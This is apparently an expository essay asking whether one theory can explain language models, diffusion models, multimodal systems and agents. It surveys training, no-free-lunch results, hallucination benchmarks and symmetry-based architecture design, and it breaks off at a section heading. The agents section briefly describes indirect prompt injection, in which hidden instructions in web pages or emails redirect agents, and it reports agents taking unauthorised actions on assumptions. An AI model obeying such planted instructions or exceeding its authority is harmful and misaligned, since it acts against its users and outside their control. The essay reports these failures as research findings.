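# Whether one theory can explain language models, diffusion models, multimodal systems and AI agents

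## The four kinds of system and what a common theory must explain

Most AI in wide use in 2026 runs on neural networks, and most of it belongs to one of four kinds or combines several. Language models write text. Diffusion models make images, video and sound from random noise. Multimodal systems handle more than one kind of data, such as a photograph and a question about it. Agents are models that run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or code interpreter, and their outputs change something outside the model. Each kind has a large literature on why it works, and the four overlap less than one might expect. It is an open question whether a single theory could cover them all. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one is on its way, but they concede that the field still has no unified framework for explaining why neural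 networks perform as well as they do.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an array of numbers, multiplies and adds them using the weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through many layers to produce the output. Any data the network handles must therefore first be converted to numbers. For text, software cuts each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each an index. A picture is already an array of numbers. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, writes its size as height × width × 3, with one value each for red, green and blue, so a 512-by-512 picture has 786,432 numbers.

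The weights start out random and the output starts out worthless. Training needs a loss, a single number measuring how wrong the output is on the training examples. Calculus then supplies the gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

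Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Training a large model takes many such steps. Simon and colleagues break the process into an architecture (the arrangement of operations, before any weights are learned), a data set, a task expressed as a loss, and a learning rule such as the formula above. Although all of these can be inspected, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step, Simon and colleagues think a theory is hard to build because the parts interact in complex ways.

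Their list describes a network only until training ends. A system in use also has a sampling procedure, the steps by which a trained model produces an output, and a surrounding loop, any software that feeds the model's outputs to tools and brings the results back. The four kinds of system differ largely in these two parts. So apart from its data, any system reflects separate choices of architecture, training objective, sampling procedure and surrounding loop.

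### One request, four kinds of system

Take the request "a red cube on a blue ball", and begin with an autoregressive model, which generates a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on those before it. The design uses an identity of probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its predecessors:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

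During training the network receives real text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. If it gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the loss is $-\ln p$, which is about 1.39 when $p$ is 0.25 and about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9. The usual architecture is the transformer, a stack of layers built around an operation called attention. Attention lets each position in the sequence draw information from other positions, in proportions that the network computes anew for every input. In an autoregressive transformer, a "causal" mask blocks each position from drawing on later ones, because those would reveal the token it has to predict. To sample text, the software picks a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. A text-only model can only write about the cube and ball, or write code that draws them. It produces "A", then "red", then "cube",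 and the procedure has no step for revising a token it has already produced.

To train a diffusion model, developers mix a random amount of noise into a real picture and adjust the network to estimate that noise. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate. Flow matching, a close relative, instead trains the network to predict the direction from noise to picture. Sampling begins with an array of pure noise. The network estimates the noise in it, the sampler removes a portion, and the cycle repeats, hundreds of times in the early systems. For the cube and ball, a text encoder turns the phrase into vectors, which the denoising network uses at every step. The whole picture sharpens together, and the cube's position above the ball results from many small corrections to all the pixels, not from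 a single step that places it there.

Diffusion models can use masking as noise instead of visual static. MaskGIT, an image generator, starts with a grid of discrete image tokens that are all masked. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes how the model predicts all positions in parallel, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and repeats until the grid is full. The same method works on words. The paper reports that LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights, performs competitively with leading autoregressive models.

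Multimodal systems come in two main designs. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses the term late fusion for a language model with separate encoders attached. An encoder turns a photograph of the cube and ball into a row of vectors, an adapter maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model processes them as if they were part of the sentence. Early fusion means one network that takes in all the data types from the start. Chameleon and Emu3 treat text and images as a single stream of tokens, so the same next-token objective covers both a caption and its picture. Mokaria and colleagues judge late fusion lighter and faster, and early fusion better at fine-grained understanding. They also describe a less resource-intensive arrangement, in which a text-only model calls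 a separate tool that describes the photograph in words. The description leaves out much of what the photograph shows. If the tool writes only "a cube and a ball", the language model can't recover which was on top.

An agent, finally, is a model plus the machinery around it. Mokaria and colleagues separate the model from the framework that gives it agency, which runs a cycle of perceiving, reasoning, remembering, planning and acting. Given the cube and ball, an agent might write a prompt for an image generator, call it, pass the result to a vision model, find the ball on top of the cube, reword the prompt and try again. A diffusion sampler also runs a network repeatedly, so repetition alone does not make an agent. Wu and colleagues base the distinction on control flow. They count a complete image generation as a single pass, and generation becomes agentic when an external controller links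 several passes, checking and refining the results. The diffusion sampler follows its schedule whatever happens, with no feedback from outside the model.

### How far the choices are independent

The four kinds can overlap because their names describe different aspects of a system. "Autoregressive" and "diffusion" each refer to an objective and a way of sampling, "multimodal" refers to the data going in and out, and "agent" refers to the loop in which the model acts. One system can fall under all four at once, and transformers are used in every kind.

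Wu and colleagues' catalogue of image generators shows that one design choice can change while others stay fixed. Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, uses a diffusion objective to train a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image and expands it again. DiT keeps the diffusion objective but replaces the U-Net with a transformer. LlamaGen keeps the transformer but trains it to predict the next image token, and it matches diffusion baselines given a good tokenizer and enough scale and data. The sampling method can also change while the objective stays fixed. DDIM kept the training procedure of earlier diffusion models and cut the computation needed to produce an image by an order of magnitude.

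| System | Architecture | Training objective | Sampling procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | U-Net | Remove noise | Repeated denoising |
| DiT | Transformer | Remove noise | Repeated denoising |
| LlamaGen | Transformer | Predict next image token | One token at a time |
| Transfusion | One transformer | Predict next text token; remove noise from image patches | Token by token for text, denoising for images |
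| DiffusionGemma | Transformer | Denoise blocks of 256 text tokens, after earlier next-token training | Parallel refinement, or one token at a time |

The last row is probably the best evidence. Google announced its experimental text model in June 2026 in *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026). *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how the team fine-tuned Gemma 4, an ordinary autoregressive language model, to denoise blocks of 256 tokens, using less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. The resulting model still accepts images. It can also still write one token at a time with only a minor loss of performance, so a single set of weights supports two sampling procedures.

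Changing these choices still involves trade-offs. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that, in Google's own benchmarks, DiffusionGemma produces 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for a Gemma 4 of the same size, but scores lower on every quality test. Changing one choice can also require changing another. Denoising works best when each position can draw on every other, which requires removing the causal mask. MonoFormer, which uses one transformer to write text autoregressively and make images by diffusion, switches the mask and the output layer between the two tasks. The choices are independent in the sense that engineers have changed each one without rebuilding the rest, but some combinations work better than others.

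The loop that surrounds the model in an agent also doesn't require an autoregressive model. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion language model from the startup Inception, supports tool use, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. IlSoftware.it's *Il modello AI Mercury 2.5 oltre ogni limite* reports that its successor supports parallel tool calls and that a customer, Augment Code, uses Mercury to select tools and compress context. The performance figures come from Inception and should be treated with caution, but they don't affect this point about how agents can be built.

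The shared parts give a common theory a starting point. But a result about transformers covers only one choice out of four, and it may not help explain sampling or what happens when a tool returns an error.

### Four questions for any common theory

A theory that claims to cover all these systems owes an answer to four questions.

1. **How is a system constructed?** An answer would explain why certain architectures suit certain data, and why the transformer has displaced more specialised designs in so many places.
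2. **How does training proceed?** This concerns the path of the weights and the loss: how fast the loss falls, and how that depends on the size of the model and the amount of data.
3. **What does the network learn?** Between input and output the network produces patterns of internal activation, its representations. A captioning model and an image generator both have to register somehow that the cube is *on* the ball, and a theory should tell us whether they do it in the same way.
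4. **How does the system behave in use, including its failures?** If the picture comes back with the ball on top, a theory should have something to offer on why that error is likelier than a green cube.

Few theories attempt to answer all four questions. Simon and colleagues want theirs to describe the training process, hidden representations, final weights and performance of networks, which covers the second and third questions and part of the fourth. Their theory does not include a sampler or a loop around the model. DiffusionGemma can write text in two ways with the same weights, at different speeds and with somewhat different quality, and an account of the training run alone cannot explain the difference. Leaving out the sampler and the loop is reasonable in a theory of training, and becomes a problem only if someone presents the theory as an account of agents.

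### Why the data must come into it

A theorem places a further demand on a common theory. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved, loosely speaking, that for any two learning algorithms, each has the lower expected error on as many possible targets as the other. Error here is measured on cases outside the training set, under a loss such as counting mistakes. Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems.

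Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version of the no-free-lunch result small enough to check by hand. Each morning somebody guesses whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of previous days. Over three days there are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories. A guessing rule must fix a guess for each of seven possible records (one empty, two of one day, four of two days), so there are $2^7 = 128$ rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, so a rule that expects the past pattern to continue does no better than one that expects the reverse.

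That average counts all eight histories equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this in effect assumes learning is impossible, because if every history is equally likely, the past gives no information about tomorrow. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, not as a description of the world. He emphasizes a formula in which performance is the inner product of two vectors, one describing the algorithm and the other the problems it will meet. An algorithm does well to the extent that the two align. People often miss his caution that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't establish which algorithm to use, since the real distribution might favor problems on which a given algorithm does badly.

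So no learner does well on arbitrary data, and a theory of why learning works must include some claim about the data. The ability of a large enough network to approximate any function cannot explain why neural networks succeed, though this is a popular explanation. Such a network can also fit random labels, and doing so does not help it predict the labels of new examples.

The claim about data might be that they are simple, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Almost all strings are incompressible, and at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real data sets are much more compressible. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels in these data sets, storing each network together with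 the corrections needed to recover the labels exactly. The total was far smaller than the raw labels for most of the tables they tried, and for standard image collections.

To study the other of Wolpert's two vectors, the same team tested whether networks favour simple patterns even in data they were not designed for. They reshaped tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to convolutional vision networks. These images have no spatial structure, yet the networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, favoured number sequences generated by short formulas, and so did untrained GPT models with random weights. This bias towards simple patterns may help explain why one architecture can work for text, images and spreadsheets.

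Wolpert objects that people who argue this way assume a particular distribution of problems and then announce that some algorithms beat others on it. Goldblum and colleagues are less open to this objection than most because they measured their data sets, though nobody can measure the next one in advance. Simplicity may explain why learning is possible across so many kinds of data, but it is too general to predict whether the ball will end up on the cube.

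Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer another way to reduce what a theory must assume. They argue that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model or set of candidate hypotheses that a person has chosen. One can then ask, without any general assumption about the world, whether the algorithm makes the best of that choice. This preserves much of learning theory, but here it mostly moves the problem, because a common theory should explain why the transformer is a good choice for both prose and photographs.

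### Redescription and prediction

It is easy to write four systems in one notation. Wu and colleagues describe image generators that plan first and render afterwards with the formula

$$p(x\mid c)=\int p(z\mid c)\,p(x\mid z,c)\,dz$$

where $c$ is the request, $z$ a plan and $x$ the picture. The formula describes those generators well. With a little ingenuity, though, $z$ could also stand for a partly denoised image, the first half of a sentence or an agent's record of tool calls, because the equation is a general rule of probability and holds for any system whatever. A theory consisting of that equation would unify all four kinds and exclude no possible result. This is redescription: it puts known facts into a common language. A predictive theory goes further and implies something measurable that its inventors did not put in.

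Redescribing a system is still useful, and it sometimes leads to predictions. For example, researchers recast diffusion sampling as solving a differential equation numerically. This left the mathematics of the trained network unchanged, but it implied that standard equation solvers should work for sampling, with a calculable tradeoff between accuracy and computing time. Engineers could test that prediction, and they used it to build faster samplers.

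Simon and colleagues ask that a theory of learning make claims that simple, repeatable measurements can check, and that it state where it stops applying. A common theory should meet the same standard and also predict results in one kind of system from measurements on another. For example, it should use measurements on a language model to make a numerical prediction about a diffusion model that nobody has trained yet. Someone would then have to train the diffusion model to test the prediction.

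## How each kind of system fails

Researchers now publish error rates for all four kinds of system, and a common theory would have to account for them. The rates count different errors, including false answers from language models; impossible pictures from diffusion models; objects that a multimodal system's caption names but the photograph lacks; and agents' tool calls with invented arguments. Ranking a language model against an image generator by these percentages makes little sense, so the most useful evidence comes from studies in which one team gave several systems the same test. Many of these errors are called hallucinations, meaning outputs that look plausible but are false, or that are impossible given the model's training data.

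### False statements and long answers in language models

An easy way to get a false statement from a language model is to ask about something that doesn't exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented terms and entities, so the only correct response is to decline or say that no such thing exists. Models made up an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the invented thing meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole cause, because changing only the wording of the question roughly halved the error rate.

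The rates also varied widely between models: 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5, 33.9% for Mistral and 73.3% for Gemma 3. Part of this spread comes from how readily each model abstains in general, since models that often declined questions about invented things also tended to decline questions about real ones.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of linked facts, comes close to isolating that effect. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.80% of the entities, so by this measure their knowledge is equally broad. Yet Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, which implies that Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. The drawback of caution is that more questions go unanswered, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half. A theory of what networks learn might explain the 38.80%, but to explain the gap between 30% and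 59% it would also have to explain why some models answer more readily than others.

Program code offers a cleaner test, because a software package (a bundle of reusable code that programs download by name) either exists or doesn't. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers five recent models, with almost 40,000 outputs from each. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist. The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 3.59% in 2024, so the best result on this measure has not improved. The ranking changes when whole outputs are counted instead of package names. GPT-5.4-mini then has the lowest rate of the five, 2.15%, mainly because it refuses 31.51% of the prompts.

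Autoregressive models can also make factual errors and repeat themselves in long answers. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, had models write up to 1,024 tokens on topics from Wikipedia, split the text into single claims and checked each claim against the source page. For LLaMA-3-8B, an autoregressive model, the page supported only 40.8% of the claims. This is an average over whole answers, so it doesn't show whether errors are more common later in an answer. Guo and Tan cite earlier work on a "snowballing effect", in which an early mistake leads to others because the model conditions all later text on it. Long text can also become repetitive without being false. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes repetition to left-to-right generation, which can get stuck when the most probable opening dominates what follows.

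### Diffusion and autoregressive text compared

If writing from left to right lets errors snowball, a model that fills in all positions together might avoid this. Guo and Tan set out to test this idea in April 2026, and their study is probably the closest so far to a controlled comparison of hallucination in the two types of language model. They paired existing models of 7 to 8 billion weights. A stricter design would train both types from scratch on the same data with the same compute, as *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* does.

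Guo and Tan first paired LLaMA-3-8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with a similar architecture and size but different training data. They then paired Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from Qwen's trained weights, so both models began with the same knowledge. They used versions without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, because tuning changes how often a model refuses. They gave each diffusion model as many denoising steps as tokens to write and removed randomness from token selection.

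The three tasks were 5,000 short factual questions, 250 prompts for long answers, and 2,000 requests to describe a species or medicine whose name the researchers had made up by recombining real names. Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the answers and agreed with human annotators on 87.8% of a sample.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B (autoregressive) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
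|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, among questions attempted | 85.94% | 95.13% | 89.06% | 92.54% |
| Correct answers, among all questions | 10.30% | 3.92% | 9.06% | 6.04% |
| Supported claims in long answers | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.35% | 87.10% | 94.05% | 98.50% |

The diffusion model did worse than its partner on every line, though all four models did badly. Among attempted questions, the gap is about nine percentage points for LLaMA and LLaDA and three and a half for Qwen and Dream. Qwen and Dream are the better-controlled pair, so some of LLaDA's deficit probably comes from its training data and not from diffusion. Even the smaller gap does not isolate the effect of the sampler, because adapting Qwen to diffusion changed its weights. Guo and Tan add that neither diffusion model had trained on denoising blocks as long as 1,024 tokens,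 so products that write in shorter blocks may do better.

The results for instruction-tuned models are harder to interpret. The tuned diffusion models accepted fewer invented names than their autoregressive counterparts, in one case 39.25% against 80.20%. Guo and Tan doubt that this reflects a better ability to tell real names from invented ones. One tuned model, LLaDA2.0-mini, began 564 of its 1,215 refusals with the same stock wording, and the tuned version of Dream often declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented.

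Guo and Tan gave Dream and LLaDA more computation on the long-answer task by raising the number of denoising steps from 128 to 1,024. Dream improved with each increase, but LLaDA's combined score for accuracy and coverage stayed near 0.27. Guo and Tan attribute the difference to the order in which the models fill in text. In practice LLaDA works mostly from left to right, so more steps change little, while Dream fills in positions out of order.

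That freedom has its own costs. Guo and Tan labelled 200 hallucinated outputs from the two diffusion models for three failures, and an output could carry more than one label:

- **Premature termination**, in 18.0% of LLaDA's broken outputs and 13.0% of Dream's. The text stops abruptly or breaks off at a separator. Typically the model has decoded two segments independently, and they don't fit together.
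- **Incomplete denoising**, in 60.0% and 44.0%. Faced with a rare name, the model settles on nonsense tokens late in the sequence, and the rest of the text deteriorates into empty symbols as it tries to connect the prompt with them.
- **Context intrusion**, in 38.0% and 58.0%. A common token such as a number or a programming keyword lands in a later position, and the model then writes towards it, so an answer about a town may turn into a coding tutorial.

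These percentages are shares of broken outputs and don't measure how often a diffusion model breaks. Guo and Tan labelled no autoregressive outputs, so their claim that the three failures are unique to diffusion is based on the proposed mechanisms, not on a count.

As with snowballing, early errors are permanent in the standard samplers that Guo and Tan used, because a token stays fixed once the model has filled it in, even if later text makes it implausible. Diffusion mainly changes where in the sequence these errors can occur. Guo and Tan left samplers that revise doubtful tokens for later work, and several groups have since proposed them.

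### Malformed bodies and other faults in generated images

Errors in images are easiest to study when the training data follow a known rule. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, made a data set of triangles, squares and pentagons in which each picture contained one to three copies of a single shape. Diffusion models trained on it still produced some pictures with a triangle next to a pentagon, a combination that never appeared in the training data. A model trained on photographs of hands produced hands with two thumbs, and hands with five fingers but no thumb.

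The same team also tested an everyday generator, asking 18 people to mark hallucinations in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The participants marked hallucinations in 52.7% of the images. This figure is only a rough guide because the model is old, the participants disagreed about what counted as a hallucination, and the instructions included objects that the prompt named but the image left out.

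Annotators for *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 343,269 generated images for physical faults. The share with at least one fault was 37.0% for FLUX.1-dev, 42.1% for Midjourney, 51.5% for Kolors 1.0 and 60.4% for Stable Diffusion 3. The most frequent label was abnormal human anatomy, at 61.53%, followed by implausible interaction between elements, at 36.45% (one image can carry several labels). The most common interaction fault was a bad overlap, in which two objects blend together without a clear boundary. Images of several people had faults more often than images of one person.

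Most of these generators date from 2024, but newer ones have the same faults. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) collects visible defects from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2, including extra limbs and the wrong number of fingers, toes or wheels. Its images were chosen for their defects, so they can't be used to estimate how often defects occur. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* that FLUX and SDXL still make errors in complex anatomy. SDXL was trained with diffusion and FLUX with flow matching, so the problem is not specific to either training objective.

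Li and colleagues also show that a fault can be confined to a small part of an image. People notice a sixth finger at once, even though it occupies very little of the picture. To teach a generator what to avoid, they took good pictures and spoiled one region of each, such as a hand, leaving the rest almost unchanged. Ordinary preference training compares whole pictures and weights every pixel equally, so they gave the spoiled region extra weight.

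A picture can also be physically plausible but fail to match the request. Asked for a red cube on a blue ball, a generator may swap the colours or put the ball on top. Triaridis and colleagues note that most earlier research on image hallucination dealt with such mismatches between text and picture. Wang and colleagues counted physical faults, so their figures do not measure how often a generator confuses attributes or spatial relations. Their category for implausible attributes, such as colour and proportion, accounts for only 0.51%, but it would not include a blue cube, which is a normal object.

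Image generators can also fail by reproducing a training picture almost exactly. This is the opposite of the failure with the mixed triangle and pentagon, which lie outside the training data. A theory has to allow the same type of model to fail in both ways.

### Multimodal systems that describe what is not there

The best-known failure of systems that read images is reporting objects that are not in the image. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, measured this in ten systems with 500 photographs and the prompt "Describe the image." The share of named objects that were not in the photograph ranged from 12.63% (InternVL2.5) to 26.62% (LLaVA-1.5) among the autoregressive systems, and from 11.69% (Dream-VL) to 19.75% (MMaDA) among the diffusion systems. The ranges overlap, and a diffusion system had the lowest rate, so the way a system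 generates text does not by itself determine how well the text matches the image.

Two diffusion systems wrote their captions twice with the same weights, first in their usual decoding order and then one token at a time from left to right.

| System | Decoding | Named objects not in the image | Captions with language errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimple | Diffusion | 19.59% | 13.8% |
| Dimple | Left to right | 16.23% | 2.0% |
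| LaViDa-LLaDA | Diffusion | 18.43% | 3.0% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | Left to right | 17.50% | 1.2% |

Language errors such as bad grammar and repetition fell sharply, while invented objects fell much less. In a second test, Atabuzzaman and Thomas halved the number of denoising steps for LaViDa-LLaDA. Language errors jumped from 3.0% to 87.6% of captions, but invented objects rose only from 18.43% to 18.87%. They conclude that decoding order governs fluency and that hallucination rates are largely invariant to it. The second claim is a little strong for Dimple, which lost about a sixth of its invented objects. Still, this is some of the best evidence available on which errors a theory of training should explain and which a theory of sampling should explain, because the networks didn't change between the two runs.

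The order in which objects enter a caption during sampling gives a modest signal of which ones the system invented. In two diffusion systems, invented objects entered the caption 22 to 26 steps later, out of 128, than objects that were in the picture. Given one invented and one real object, guessing that the later one was invented would be right about 70% of the time in the better case.

Other errors come from patterns learned from text. In a test called POPE, the system answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The hardest version uses objects that often appear with those in the photograph, such as a fork with a plate. All thirteen systems in Atabuzzaman and Thomas's results were less accurate on that version than on randomly chosen objects. Some older autoregressive systems answered yes to more than 95% of the questions. Atabuzzaman and Thomas contrast this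 with the diffusion systems, most of which lean towards no. But recent autoregressive systems also lean towards no, with Qwen2.5-VL answering yes only 33 to 39% of the time. A system's age seems to affect its answers at least as much as its sampling procedure does.

Diffusion systems that answer questions about images also tend to choose longer answers. Atabuzzaman and Thomas gave the systems photographs of birds with four possible descriptions and varied only the length of each description. LaViDa-Dream chose the correct description 96.50% of the time when it was longer than the others, but only 2.80% of the time when it was shorter, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Autoregressive systems show the same bias more weakly. On easy questions about dogs, where the wrong options described very different animals, most of the diffusion systems were nearly perfect whatever the lengths, so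 length affects the choice mainly when the picture is hard to interpret. In LaViDa-LLaDA, the choice was nearly always fixed at the first denoising step.

The language model inside a system can also affect how the system classifies images. LaViDa comes in two versions with the same vision encoder and training procedure but different language models. When labeling faces by perceived race, the version built on Dream placed 84% of Southeast Asian faces and 63% of Latino Hispanic faces in the East Asian category. The version built on LLaDA tended to place the same groups under Indian and White. The ambiguity of perceived race as a label would not explain why the two versions erred in different directions.

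Vision-language models also struggle with counting and spatial judgement. Wang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to find faults in a set of generated images, such as a missing finger or two objects that run into each other. GPT-4o found 31.9% of the faulty pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 79.6%, but only 55.8% of the pictures it flagged were faulty. That is not much better than chance if the test pictures were as evenly split between faulty and sound as the full data set. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 82% of judgements about anatomy.

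### Agents: wrong calls and unwanted actions

When an agent makes a mistake, it acts on it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, July 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures, covering 19 benchmarks. It found that tool errors concentrate where the agent turns an intention into a call, and that the agent gets a parameter or function name wrong more often than it misunderstands the task. ToolScan, one of the benchmarks, distinguishes seven errors: too few calls, repeated calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, invented function names and badly formatted output.

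Invented tool parameters resemble the facts that language models invent. When a user's request omits something a tool requires, such as a flight date, models tend to supply a plausible value instead of asking. Stricter output formats do not prevent this. In one category of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, models in a dedicated function-calling mode averaged about 77.5 incorrect call counts, compared with 21 for models given ordinary text prompts.

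Longer tasks are harder even when each step is easy. Web agents completed 40 to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when researchers placed the same tasks inside a longer history of interaction, although the information they needed was still available. They mostly failed because they lost track of the goal and repeated unproductive actions.

Developers often respond by adding scaffolding, the software and extra steps around the model. Albayaydh and colleagues describe the returns as uneven. On TravelPlanner, where an agent must plan a trip under many constraints at once, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time. A later reasoning model managed about 10%, and a combination with an external program that checks plans reached about 65%. Less targeted additions did worse:

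- More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in the majority of runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an evaluation of over 21,000 agent runs.
- In a test of ten agents, neither longer reasoning nor choosing among several attempts gave reliable gains, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had succeeded.
- Teams of agents frequently did little better than a single agent, and most of their failures came from unclear roles and poor communication.

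Many of these results come from models that are two or three years old, and agents have since become much better at short, well-specified tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in eighteen months, while people succeed on about 78% of the tasks. The absolute rates in the synthesis probably understate how well current systems perform. The findings about where errors occur may hold up longer, since several of the papers independently arrived at similar categories.

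Some agent failures have little to do with skill. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. In a 2024 benchmark with 1,054 test cases, an agent built on GPT-4 did this about 24% of the time, and about 47% when the attacker reinforced the hidden text. Models with safety training did it less often, but still sometimes. Agents also exceed their authority when there is no attacker. In a simulated environment with high-stakes tools such as banking, even the safest agent made potentially severe errors in 23.9% of cases, often because the instructions were vague and it acted on an assumption.

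### Shared failures and failures of one kind

Sorting the failures by the part of the system that they require gives a different grouping from the four product categories.

| Failure | Where it occurs | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a fact, object or parameter | Language models of both types, multimodal systems, agents | A gap in knowledge or instructions |
| Building on an early mistake | Language models of both types, agents, probably image diffusion | A procedure that continues from its own output |
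| Choosing by a textual cue such as length | Autoregressive and diffusion multimodal systems | Text that offers a shortcut |
| Malformed bodies | Image generators | A picture as output |
| Incomplete denoising, context intrusion | Diffusion language models | A sampler that can fill later positions first |
| Unauthorised actions | Agents | Tools and access |

Invention is the most widely shared failure. Diffusion language models invent things at least as much as autoregressive ones, so writing from left to right can't be the main cause. Image generators are harder to compare. A sixth finger is also a plausible-looking invention, but an ordinary image generator always produces a picture, while a language model can decline to answer. The difference between 30% and 59% on *KGHaluBench* came from abstaining, so it has no obvious counterpart in image generators. A single explanation for both kinds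 of system would have to concern what the network has learned and leave out how readily it answers.

Early mistakes persist in several kinds of system for similar reasons. Autoregressive models and standard diffusion language models keep the tokens they have written, and Albayaydh and colleagues describe agents that cannot detect and undo a wrong step. An image sampler can in principle change every pixel until the end, but Triaridis and colleagues found that images seemed to have settled with about 400 of 1,000 steps left, and stopped trying to correct them at that point.

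Few failures are limited to one kind of system. Malformed hands can appear only in systems that output images, but they may not require diffusion, since a model such as LlamaGen that generates image tokens one at a time could also draw a sixth finger. Reporting an absent object requires an image as input, though a text-only model can make a similar error if it relies on another tool's incomplete description. Premature termination is not clearly specific to diffusion either, because an autoregressive model can also stop too soon. Only the cause that Guo and Tan propose, that two separately decoded segments do not fit together, is particular to diffusion. Context intrusion is the most likely of these failures to be specific to diffusion, because a model that writes strictly from left to right has no later token to write towards.

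Hidden instructions can mislead any language model that reads an untrusted document. A misled chatbot gives a bad answer, which a person may still catch. An agent can send an email or delete a file before anyone reads its output, so how dangerous the same model is depends on which actions the surrounding software allows.

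## Deriving architectures from symmetry and composition

Two theories try to derive the layers of an untrained network from properties of the data. Geometric deep learning derives them from symmetry. Categorical deep learning extends the method to operations that are not symmetries, and its proponents present it as a theory of every architecture.

### Symmetry as a claim about the data

A symmetry is a transformation that preserves what matters about an input. A photograph of a cube still shows a cube after the cube moves ten pixels to the left. *Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) takes its plan from Felix Klein's 1872 proposal to classify geometries by the transformations that preserve the properties they study. Euclidean geometry, for example, studies lengths and angles, which rotation and translation preserve. Bronstein and colleagues thought deep learning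 resembled geometry before Klein, with many architectures and few principles connecting them.

Their argument begins with the curse of dimensionality. If we know only that a small change in the input produces a small change in the correct output, we need at least one example from each region of the input space. Even if we divide each input value only into high and low, $d$ values give $2^d$ regions. Ten values give 1,024 regions, and three hundred give about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A small colour picture has hundreds of thousands of values. So learning needs a stronger assumption about the data, as Wolpert's theorem also implies. Symmetry is one such assumption, and an engineer can build it directly into the layers.

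A network $f$ can respect a symmetry in two ways. Let $g$ be a transformation and $x$ an input. Invariance means the output stays the same, $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$, which suits a network that names the object in a picture. Equivariance means the output transforms along with the input, $f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$. A denoising network should be equivariant to shifts, because its estimate of the noise should move with the noisy picture.

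A designer chooses the transformations that should not matter, then solves for the layers that respect them. The transformations must form a group, meaning that applying one after another gives a transformation also in the collection, and each has an inverse that undoes it.

### Three pixels in a ring

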